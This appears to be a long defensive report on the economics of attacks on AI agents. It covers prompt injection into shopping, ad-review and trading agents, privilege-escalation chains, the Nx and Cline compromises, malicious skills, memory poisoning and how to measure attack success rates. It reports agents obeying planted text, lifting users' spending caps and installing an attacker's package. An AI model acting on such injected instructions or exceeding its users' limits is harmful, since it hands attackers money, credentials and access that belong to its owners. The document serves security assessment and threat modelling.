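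The merchant earns nothing from first place unless it leads to a sale. In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues tested, the customer must approve the cart, so she can refuse the shoes. First place alone may do little to change her mind, as Salvi and colleagues found when their chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

If the agent buys the top-ranked product without asking the customer, the seller ranked first makes a sale. The rival makes $4 on every kettle he sells. Each successful attack on a text generator was worth $0.40 to him, because it put one customer in ten off a competing kettle. If an agent chooses and buys the kettle instead, and would have picked his one time in ten anyway, a successful attack is worth $4 × 0.9, or $3.60. The gain can be much bigger for a larger contract. If the shop's agent picks a packaging supplier for the year and the supplier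 makes $5,000 on the contract, a bidder who had a one-in-ten chance of winning anyway would gain $4,500 from a successful attack.

An attacker can also try to change which website an agent trusts. The other campaign that Zscaler found used a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page contained instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. When the researchers gave the 26 models the real DeBank site for comparison, none accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other pages.

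A wrong answer about DeBank doesn't pay the attacker immediately. He presumably profits later, if the user or her agent follows the recommendation and gives the fake site something valuable. V is therefore the chance of that happening multiplied by the value of what he can take.

### Approval for a scam advertisement

Advertising companies use AI systems to check advertisements before showing them. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a web page designed to influence such a check. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, along with a claim that it had already passed a compliance check. On one page the researchers counted 24 separate attempts to inject instructions.

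Unit 42 believed this was the first reported case of its kind on the live web. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertising checker. The 24 attempts are therefore evidence that someone valued the approval, but not that they obtained it.

An approval is valuable to the scammer only because of the sales that follow. Suppose an approved advertisement runs for two days before complaints stop it. In that time, 50 people pay $40 each for the glasses, and the advertising space costs $500. If the scammer sends nothing and keeps all the money, V is $1,500. If each submission costs him $5 in time and new accounts, he breaks even when one in 300 is approved.

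A careless reviewer might have passed the advertisement even without the injected text. If one in five such advertisements would have passed anyway, the text adds only $1,200 to his expected gain from an approval. But once he has written the text, he can add it to every page he makes at almost no cost, so even a small improvement in his chances would be worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to other verdicts. Unit 42 also found a personal website with instructions for AI recruitment tools to rate its owner as extremely qualified. If the tool only decides whom to interview, the owner gains a better chance of a job, but the employer can still turn the owner down after the interview.

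### False news for trading agents

An attacker can also profit from a decision that neither pays him nor grants a request he made. For example, a trading agent's purchases can push up the price of shares he already owns.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* assumed an attacker who can only post text in public, where the agent will read it along with other news. The researchers built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 US shares. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's decision. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded 14% of the time, while false market information succeeded 62%. Two short false reports, one of them about the arrest of a chief executive, succeeded in every run on all 15 shares.

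These reports, like the false courier's note, contain no instructions, so training the agent to ignore strangers' instructions would not help. Using a more capable model helped only partly. In a smaller test with five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time.

The researchers measured the roughly $16,000 of orders per agent by replaying two months of real prices for six stocks. Each agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000, so each false post led it to commit about 80% of what it could spend.

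The attacker's profit of about $10 per agent from buying before the agents do is an estimate based on a rough formula for how far an order moves a price. The formula used a value suited to thinly traded shares. The six companies in the replay are larger than companies with such shares, so $10 is probably too high for them. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has capital, a broker and fast access to the market, none of which the researchers allowed the attacker in their tests.

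Suppose making the trade costs him $500, including his time and the risk to his own money. If 62% of agents react and each one that does earns him $10, at least 81 agents must read his post for him to break even. *Fake News, Real Crashes* does not establish how many agents would be needed in practice. Agents built on similar models may react together, so nearly all of them could react, or almost none. L could be large, because regulators already treat this kind of trading as market manipulation and his broker has a record of his orders.

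An owner who checks her account only for losses could miss an attacker who was choosing her agent's trades. After two months of false good news, the agents had on average $1,309 more than they would have had without it, mostly because one share rose sharply. After two months of false bad news, they had $309 less.

### How to list and value an agent's decisions

An agent's permissions show which systems it can use, but not who would want it to decide differently. The person responsible for the agent can take four steps to estimate what attackers could gain from its ordinary work.

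1. List each decision the agent makes that affects who gets money, goods or approval. A single task may contain several, and a refusal counts as a decision too.
2. For each decision, write down who would profit if it changed, and how much more they would get than they do now. Include customers, suppliers and competitors as well as criminals.
3. Find the largest sum the agent can commit without a person's approval, both in one decision and in a day. Count a limit only if ordinary software enforces it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got around users' policies and lifted their spending caps.
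4. Find out whether the decision can be reversed, who would notice that it was wrong, and how long that person would have. Use this to estimate the chance that the decision stands.

V for each decision is the extra amount from step 2, capped at the limit from step 3, multiplied by the chance from step 4.

In the shop example, the assistant can refund up to $100 without approval and can also send replacements for lost items. The shop sells some products for outside sellers, who pay for refunds on their own goods. The table uses invented figures.

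| Decision | Who profits if it changes | Limit without approval | Chance it stands | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim qualify? | A customer with a false claim for $100 | $100 | 40% | $40 |
| How much is due? | A customer who is owed $40 and gets $100 | $100 | 40% | $24 |
| Which account gets the money? | A thief who redirects another customer's $100 refund and pays half to a mule | $100 | 90% | $45 |
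| Should the shop send a replacement? | A customer who can resell a $250 coffee machine for $150 | None | 80% | $120 |
| Should the shop refuse the claim? | A seller who would otherwise have to refund $100 | None | 50% | $50 |

The first row uses the earlier example of a $100 refund and accounts for the payment provider reversing 60% of false refunds. The redirected refund is less likely to be reversed because the claim is genuine, so nothing looks wrong until the real customer asks where her money is. If the payment service can return money only to the card that paid for the order, the assistant doesn't decide where to send the refund, and the owner can delete the redirected refund's row.

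The replacement has the highest value, although no money leaves the shop's account. The $100 limit doesn't apply to it, because whoever set the limit was thinking about payments. The shop can reverse the decision only until the courier collects the parcel.

A wrongly refused claim is easy to overlook because the refusal appears to save money. A seller could add text to his product description that leads the assistant to reject valid claims. He doesn't need a money mule or a false account because he already has the customer's payment, and the decision stands unless the customer complains to a person. Suppose 20 customers a month make valid claims of $50 each against him. He gains an average of $10 a month if the attack works on 1% of them, and $500 if it works on half.

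The number of attempts, n, also differs from row to row. A customer with a false claim needs an order for each attempt, whereas one product description can affect everyone who tries to return the product. The owner should estimate n separately for each decision before calculating a break-even success rate. For example, if 50 attempts to obtain a replacement cost $200 in total, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 3.3%. With the same cost and number of attempts, the customer who inflates a $40 refund needs a success rate of 17%.

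The daily limit caps the total an attacker can take. Without it, twenty false refunds of $100 would cost the shop $2,000, even if each is within the limit for a single refund. If the payment service stops all refunds at $500 a day until somebody reviews them, an attacker can take at most $500 before the review, whatever his success rate. If each refund has a 40% chance of standing, he would keep $200 of that on average.

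## What an attacker gains by escalating privileges

Suppose the online shop gives its assistant a credential for tracking parcels. Parcel locations are worth almost nothing to a thief. But the developers were in a hurry, and the same credential may also open the order database. That database may contain a password for the release system, which puts new versions of the shop's website online. An attacker with that password could add code to the site that copies every customer's card number at checkout.

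An attacker can escalate his privileges this way, so an estimate of the parcel credential's value to him has to include every system he might reach with it.

### How to value a chain of permissions

Suppose the stolen credential opens the order database 30% of the time, and the data there is worth $20,000 to the attacker, or $4 for each of the shop's 5,000 customers. From the database he gets into the release system 10% of the time, and control of that system is worth $200,000. All these figures are invented. The expected value of the credential is

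0.3 × ($20,000 + 0.1 × $200,000) = $12,000

The value of each step is easiest to calculate backwards from the last system. An attacker inside the database has $20,000 of data and a 10% chance of $200,000, which adds $20,000 on average, so getting into the database is worth $40,000. An attacker with the credential has a 30% chance of getting in, so the credential is worth $12,000. The same method works for longer chains.

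The attacker reaches the release system only 3% of the time, but that system accounts for half of the credential's $12,000 value. An owner who left it out as too unlikely would value the credential at $6,000.

A change early in the chain affects everything after it. If the shop halves the chance that the credential opens the database, the total falls by half, to $6,000. If it halves the chance of getting from the database to the release system, the total falls only to $9,000.

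The 10% has to be the attacker's chance once he is in the database, which may be much higher than his chance at an average shop. Developers who gave a parcel-tracking credential access to every order were probably careless elsewhere too. If half of such shops also leave a password for the release system in the database, the credential is worth 0.3 × ($20,000 + 0.5 × $200,000), or $36,000.

Later steps also take time and may expose the attacker. If trying to enter the release system costs him $5,000, he will still try, because he expects to get $20,000 from the attempt, and the credential is worth $10,500. If the attempt costs him $25,000, he will sell the customer data and stop, so the credential is worth $6,000.

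Suppose an attacker spends $200 to plant 1,000 messages, hoping to get the credential. A second copy would give him no further access, so only the first success has value. If the attempts are independent and the credential is worth $12,000, he breaks even at a success rate of about 0.0017% per message, compared with 0.2% when each success gets him a $100 refund.

### Borrowed authority, stolen credentials and lasting access

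How long an attacker can use an agent's permissions depends on how he obtained them.

| What the attacker has | Example at the shop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's authority for one action | The assistant refunds an order because of a false note | When the assistant finishes the task |
| The agent's credential | The attacker logs in to the order database himself | When the credential expires or the shop revokes it |
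| Something in the agent's memory or software | A stored instruction affects later conversations | When somebody finds it and removes it |

An attacker who borrows an agent's authority makes it a confused deputy, and he can do only what the agent's tools allow. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other extension the user had installed could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks, because the assistant didn't check that the request came from the user. An extension could get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

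Coding agents usually have more permissions that an attacker can use. According to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, many of them can run commands with all the permissions of the person signed in to the computer. NVIDIA's researchers created a fake software library and tested how agents would handle content an outsider had added to it. The coding agent Cursor refused one version of the attack and warned the user. In another, the user asked Cursor to review a proposed change, and Cursor installed a package the change required. The package gave the researchers control of the computer.

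The researchers used Cursor's authority for only one action, installing a package, but that action gave them access that could outlast the task. NVIDIA, like David C, advises developers to assume that an attacker can control everything the agent does. An owner who follows this advice should consider what an attacker could gain from every command the agent can run, including those that install software, rather than only the ones it needs for its job.

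An attacker who steals an agent's credential may be able to do more than the agent's tools allow. For example, the shop's assistant may have a tool that looks up one order at a time, while its credential lets the holder copy the whole database.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool that programmers use to build software. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of it on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, explains how the attacker got from one permission to the next:

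1. Anyone could propose a change to Nx's code on GitHub, and an automated job checked the title of each proposal. Because of a flaw, the job would run commands that somebody had put in the title.
2. The job had a token that could read and change the whole repository. In February 2023 GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories, but Nx's repository was older and still had the broader setting.
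3. The attacker used this token to run Nx's publishing job with a script of his own. The publishing job had access to the npm token, and the script stole it.
4. The attacker used the npm token to publish the malicious versions.

At first, the attacker could only propose a change, which anyone on GitHub could do. Four steps later, the attacker could put code on the computers of people who trusted Nx. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that Nx was downloaded 4.6 million times a week. The malicious versions were available for four hours.

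On each computer where it was installed, the malware ran with the programmer's permissions. It collected credentials and posted them in a new public repository under the programmer's own GitHub account. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands of working credentials in them. In a third wave, the attacker used only two users' accounts to expose more than 500 of one organisation's repositories.

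Two-thirds of the 480 accounts belonged to organisations, and one employee's token may open an employer's repositories. An attacker can therefore gain much more from a programmer's token than from anything the programmer owns. For the same reason, the 480 accounts can't be used to calculate what share of the 1,700 users the attacker went on to exploit.

The malware also looked for the AI coding tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on each computer and instructed them to find files that might contain secrets. These tools gave the attacker no extra permissions, because the malware was already running under the programmer's account. They could only save the attacker the work of writing a search that would suit every computer.

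They did this badly. About half the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned nothing sensitive. Overall, the AI tools yielded data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so the malware's ordinary code evidently took most of the secrets.

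The stolen tokens remained useful for days. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the first public repositories. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* dates the wave that exposed private repositories to 28 and 29 August, when most of the tokens still worked. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, leaving only about 5% working.

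Wiz confirmed that secrets and private code were exposed, but nobody has established what the attacker earned. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the malware searched for it. The attacker posted the secrets publicly, which gave other criminals a chance to use them first and probably reduced their value to him.

A stolen GitHub token can also give an attacker access to a company's cloud systems. Google Cloud reports that an attacker it calls UNC6426 went from a compromised npm package to full administrator permissions on AWS in less than 72 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*, the attacker used a stolen GitHub token to get into the company's source code, then used a trust arrangement between GitHub and the cloud provider to get temporary cloud credentials. The role attached to those credentials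 had too many permissions, so the attacker could create administrator privileges, copy data and damage the company's systems. The attacker could also use the temporary credentials to set up access that would last after they expired.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an AI tool for writing software. In December 2025, its developers assigned an AI agent to sort and answer issues, the public problem reports that anyone with a GitHub account can file. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) reports that the agent could read Cline's code, write replies to issues and run commands on a temporary computer, but could not change the code or publish a release.

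However, the agent's job shared stored files with another automated job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who used an issue to take control of the agent could replace some of those files. The nightly job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load them and run the attacker's code.

Those credentials could publish more than test versions. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that npm ties a token to a package, while the stores for Cline's editor extension tie a token to a publisher. None of them distinguishes test versions from finished ones, so a thief could have sent an update to users of the extension, which had five million installs, according to Cline.

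Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It replaced those for the editor extension but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked them all.

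On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed available for about eight hours, and grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download a package more than once.

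The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without the user's consent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found that, apart from the version number, nothing else had changed from the previous release. It also said that nobody had accessed users' data. The confirmed harm is therefore an unwanted program on up to 4,000 computers.

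The thief could have done much worse with the same token. If each of the 4,000 downloads had given him a different programmer's credentials, and he had sold them for a hypothetical $5 each, he would have made $20,000. Nobody knows why he installed OpenClaw instead, but he may have wanted attention, like the hacker who put a defective wiper into Amazon's coding extension.

It's also uncertain how he got the token. The grith.ai article says he did it through an issue title that the agent read and obeyed, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method is not public. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the issue-handling agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't tell whether the intruder had used it. The evidence shows that the agent offered a route to the token and that somebody misused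 the token, and it's likely that they got it through the agent.

Cline's agent and Nx's title-checking job had much the same weakness. Both could run commands and handled text that any stranger could write. At Nx, ordinary software ran the commands in a title, while at Cline a model read the title and might run them. Rizwan says that giving a model this ability amounts to giving it to every GitHub user.

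A list of the agent's own permissions would not have revealed the danger at Cline. An agent's owner also needs to list every place where the agent can leave something that a more powerful system will later load. For example, the shop's assistant may be unable to change the website directly, but if it can save files in a folder that the release system uses to build the website, that folder belongs on the list.

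### A Google account with more access than it appeared to have

Attackers can sometimes gain greater permissions without fooling a model or stealing a token. On 15 January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described two ways to do this in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems. Both gave the attacker access to a "service agent", which is an account, not an AI system. Google creates these accounts so that its services can act for a customer, and often gives them broad permissions across the customer's project.

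The first route went through Ray, software that spreads AI work over a cluster of computers. A user with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, could open a command line on the cluster's main computer and control it completely. From there, the user could take the service agent's token and use it to read and change stored files, logs and databases in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service.

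The service agent's role included permission to obtain credentials for other accounts, but Google had restricted what the token itself could do, and the researchers' attempt to use that permission failed. An owner who looked only at the role would have wrongly concluded that an attacker with the token could obtain those credentials.

The other route started with permission to update an AI agent. A user with this permission could add code to one of the agent's tools, and the code would run when somebody used the tool. The code could then take the token of a different service agent, which let the user read all the AI agent's conversations, its memories and the project's stored files.

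Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team to consider changes. Each part may have worked as designed, but a customer who makes somebody a Viewer reasonably expects that person only to be able to view things. The customer has to use the account's actual permissions to estimate what it is worth to an attacker. Suppose the shop gives a contractor a Viewer account that shows only technical settings, and a Ray cluster is running half the time. If the cluster's service agent can read customer data worth $20,000 to a thief, one who steals the contractor's password at a random moment can expect to gain $10,000.

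Unit 42's later research, *Double Agents*, found a similar problem in the default settings for agents on Vertex AI. The researchers deployed an agent containing a malicious tool and took its service agent's credentials, which let them read every stored file in the customer's project and download some of Google's restricted software. Google confirmed that they couldn't have altered the software it supplies to other customers.

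Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also advised customers to replace the default account with their own account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make this change themselves, so an owner who still uses the default account should assume that the agent's credential gives access to all the project's stored files.

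Both teams were demonstrating flaws, but criminals also look for accounts of this kind. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes an extortion gang, JINX-0163, that consistently targets accounts belonging to software rather than people. In some cases the gang needed only one account with too many permissions, or one exposed configuration file, to get a full list of an organisation's secrets.

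### Malicious add-ons for agents

An attacker can also publish an add-on, which developers call a "skill", and wait for people to install it in their agents. A skill contains instructions, and sometimes small programs, for how an agent should do a particular task and which tools and data it should use. The agent already has its owner's permissions, so a malicious skill can use them as soon as someone installs it.

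The security company ESET (2026) counted malicious skills from popular public repositories between March and May 2026.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Different skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious skills | About 10,000 | Over 25,000 |
| Skills blocked as malicious | About 600 | Over 3,000 |
| Malicious share | 1% | About 0.3% |

ESET found five times as many malicious skills by the end, but it was scanning 15 times as many skills, so the malicious share fell by about two-thirds. The figures are good evidence that attackers are producing more of these skills or that ESET is finding more of them, but not that a skill picked at random had become more likely to be malicious.

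ESET first sets aside skills that look harmless, then labels the files in each remaining skill by what they can do. Of the remaining skills, 84% ran commands without the user starting them, 31% downloaded other companies' tools, 31% hid some of what they did, and 6% loaded credentials from the computer. ESET notes that many of these abilities have legitimate uses and that the risk comes from certain combinations, especially when a skill has no clear purpose.

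Only some of the 3,000 malicious skills are traps for the people who install them. One notable group contained tools for attacking company networks and stealing passwords, which a criminal might install on purpose. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, likewise reports that attackers plant some skills for unsuspecting users and offer others openly to fellow attackers. ESET also blocked a skill for evaluating videos because its developers could have changed it to send them the user's access key, but ESET did not report that anyone had done so.

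The count also covers skills rather than installations. One malicious skill installed by 10,000 people could be worth more to an attacker than all the others together, and a skill nobody installs is worth nothing. To estimate an attacker's gain, we would need to know how many agents used each skill and what permissions those agents had.

ESET warns that a malicious skill may wait to act until the user gives the agent the access it needs, or may change the agent's behaviour gradually. ESET found one skill that could rewrite itself and save information to keep the changes. Somebody who found that skill harmless at installation could not rely on that check a month later.

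### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means getting a false statement or an instruction into the notes that an agent saves for later sessions, as Greshake and colleagues did with their mock assistant. It was among four kinds of attack on agents that different research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, as Constantin reports. At the shop, an attack could work as follows:

1. A dishonest seller writes in a product description that customers have agreed not to return his goods.
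2. The assistant reads the description while helping a customer and saves the statement as a useful fact.
3. The conversation ends, and the seller removes the statement from his description.
4. A month later, another customer asks to return one of his products. The program around the model loads the saved note, and the assistant refuses.

By then the product description looks harmless, and the assistant may treat the note as reliable because it appears in the shop's own records. The shop has to find and delete the note. Replacing the assistant's credentials would not help, because the seller never had them.

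The seller needed to fool the assistant only once, but the note can affect many conversations. How many depends on who shares the memory. If the assistant keeps a separate set of notes for each customer, the seller has to attack each set. If it keeps one set for everybody, a single successful attack affects every customer and may also affect staff who use the assistant. An instruction the assistant saved while talking to a customer could then take effect while it is working for the manager, with the manager's permissions.

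As with lasting access to someone's ChatGPT conversations, the value of a poisoned note depends on how many weeks it lasts. If the shop has the same chance d of finding it each week, it lasts 1/d weeks on average. Suppose the note saves the seller $50 a week in refunds. With a 5% chance of discovery each week, it lasts 20 weeks on average and is worth $1,000. If staff check the assistant's memory every week and recognise such a note half the time, it lasts two weeks on average and is worth $100.

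An attacker may also poison an agent's memory before the agent can do anything valuable. The service agent that Shparaga and Hasson reached through AI agents on Vertex AI had every permission over stored memories, so an intruder could presumably have changed them as well as read them. When the shop's assistant could only answer questions, a planted instruction may have been worth just $0.50 per misled customer. If the shop later lets the assistant issue refunds and keeps its old memory, the same instruction could be worth $100 each time it works, with no further effort from the attacker. The shop should therefore check or clear the memory before it adds the refund tool.

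## Estimating how often attacks succeed and what they cost

An owner who knows an attack's break-even success rate still has to find out whether attackers can reach it. Success rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 94% because testers counted different things, allowed different numbers of attempts and used different safeguards. The owner will learn more by testing her own agent than by copying any of these figures.

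### How to measure the success rate

The owner can measure the rate in five steps.

1. Choose one harmful outcome that an attacker would value, and define it so that software can check it. For the online shop, this might be "the payment service issues a refund on an order that doesn't qualify".
2. Decide what the attacker knows and how many attempts he gets. A stranger who plants a product review can't see the assistant's system prompt, but a former employee may remember it.
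3. Build a copy of the whole system, with the same model, tools, filters and payment limits, but with invented customers and no real money.
4. Let the testers see what happens and improve their attacks on one set of orders. Then measure the finished attacks on orders they haven't used.
5. Report the successes, the attempts and an interval for the rate, along with the attacker's knowledge and the safeguards.

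Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test. An attacker tries to make an agent with access to email send him private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker controls one email, which the user asks the agent to summarise, and he doesn't know what the user and the agent have already discussed. Google uses software to improve the email over many rounds, then counts how often it works across a varied set of invented conversations.

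The definition of success in step 1 can change the rate a lot. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% met the full definition. A thief who wants one refund and won't come back may not care whether the customer notices, so 16% is closer to his success rate.

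### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose the shop's testers make 300 independent attempts to get a false refund, and three succeed. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The attacker in the earlier example broke even at a success rate of 0.2%, because 1,000 planted messages cost $200 and each success brought a $100 refund. The low end of the interval is about equal to that break-even rate, so the attack is probably profitable.

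Now suppose none of the 300 attempts succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.)

An attacker who succeeds 0.9% of the time would still make $700 from his 1,000 messages. At the break-even rate of 0.2%, there is a 55% chance that all 300 attempts fail, so the owner learns very little from that result about whether the attack pays. She would need about 1,500 failures in a row to put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.2%.

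The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. If the testers sent 30 different messages ten times each, and each message either always works or never does, they have effectively made 30 attempts, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. No interval accounts for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

### Fixed tests and adapted attacks

A US government test from January 2025 shows how much a better attack can change the result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in four settings, including an office and a bank.

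The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

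CAISI then looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The tasks included sending a harmless email, running a malicious program, and stealing a large amount of data. Running the program had a high success rate, while stealing the data had a low one but would do far more harm than sending the email. An owner should therefore multiply each task's success rate by its value instead of using the average for all of them.

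The model is now old, but results from fixed tests are still misleading. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the attacks on one benchmark and raised success rates against four recent models from nearly zero to between 33% and 90%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer reveal much about them. OpenAI therefore trained another model to search for new attacks.

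A long list of attacks can also contain very little variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. Researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both with methods neither had seen. In each copy's worst case, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11.

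The researchers think the first tool kept finding the same few tricks, worded differently. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain much of the gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four experiments. A shop whose supplier advertises "thousands of successful attacks" in its testing should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains unusually detailed figures. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

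| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browsing, Anthropic added a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls. Safeguards cut the success rate of browsing attack attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, so they mattered more than the change of model.

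The browsing result does not rule out profitable attacks on an agent with the same protection, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* raised the possibility that the problem was over. Anthropic made 1,290 attempts in the 129 scenarios. If they were all independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.23%. If the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 129 pieces of evidence and the limit is 2.3%. Both limits are above the shop's break-even rate of 0.2%.

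The tests may also underestimate or overestimate how often real attacks succeed. In the coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models, and an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. But the automated attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try.

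A model's resistance to attack can vary widely with the job it is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A shop therefore couldn't use the coding result to estimate the risk of having the model click through its order pages.

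Developers decide which of their own tests to publish, so outside contests are a useful comparison. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model and that the more capable models weren't consistently safer.

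The players could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to get it to make, which few real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. But a dishonest customer of the shop could read the agent's reply and continue the same conversation, which the players couldn't do.

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the earlier contest, hosted a newer one from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its public record of model tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates may not apply to hijacking alone, because the company's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

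The tracker also tests prompt injection separately. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The choice of model could therefore determine whether an attack on the shop is profitable, but only a test of the shop's own system can show how much of the difference remains with its filters and payment limits in place.

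### What the rate leaves out

Even within one contest, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, players made 271,588 attempts. After seeing how the agent responded, they submitted only 67,634 for an official verdict. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted. Abandoned attempts also use an attacker's resources, so estimates of his expected gain should use the lower rate.

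Testing a model without its tools can overstate how often attacks succeed if a favourable reply counts as a success, as in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. It can also understate the rate if the test misses attacks that arrive through a tool, such as a false note in a courier's records.

The number of attempts does not measure harm either. If the shop's filter blocks 5,000 injections in a month, someone is trying to attack the shop, but the attempts may have cost it nothing. Even the 8,648 successful attacks in the contest took nobody's money. To estimate losses, the owner has to find out which successful attacks led to payments that nobody reversed.

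An agent can also score well on an attack test by doing no work. Help Net Security reports that a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a newer defence in one test, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The shop should therefore include honest refund claims in the same test and count how many the assistant handles correctly.

### Why attempts are not independent

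If attempts were independent, the usual formula for repeated attempts would turn the rate for one attempt into the rate for many. The reported rates are much lower than the formula predicts:

| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, injection benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
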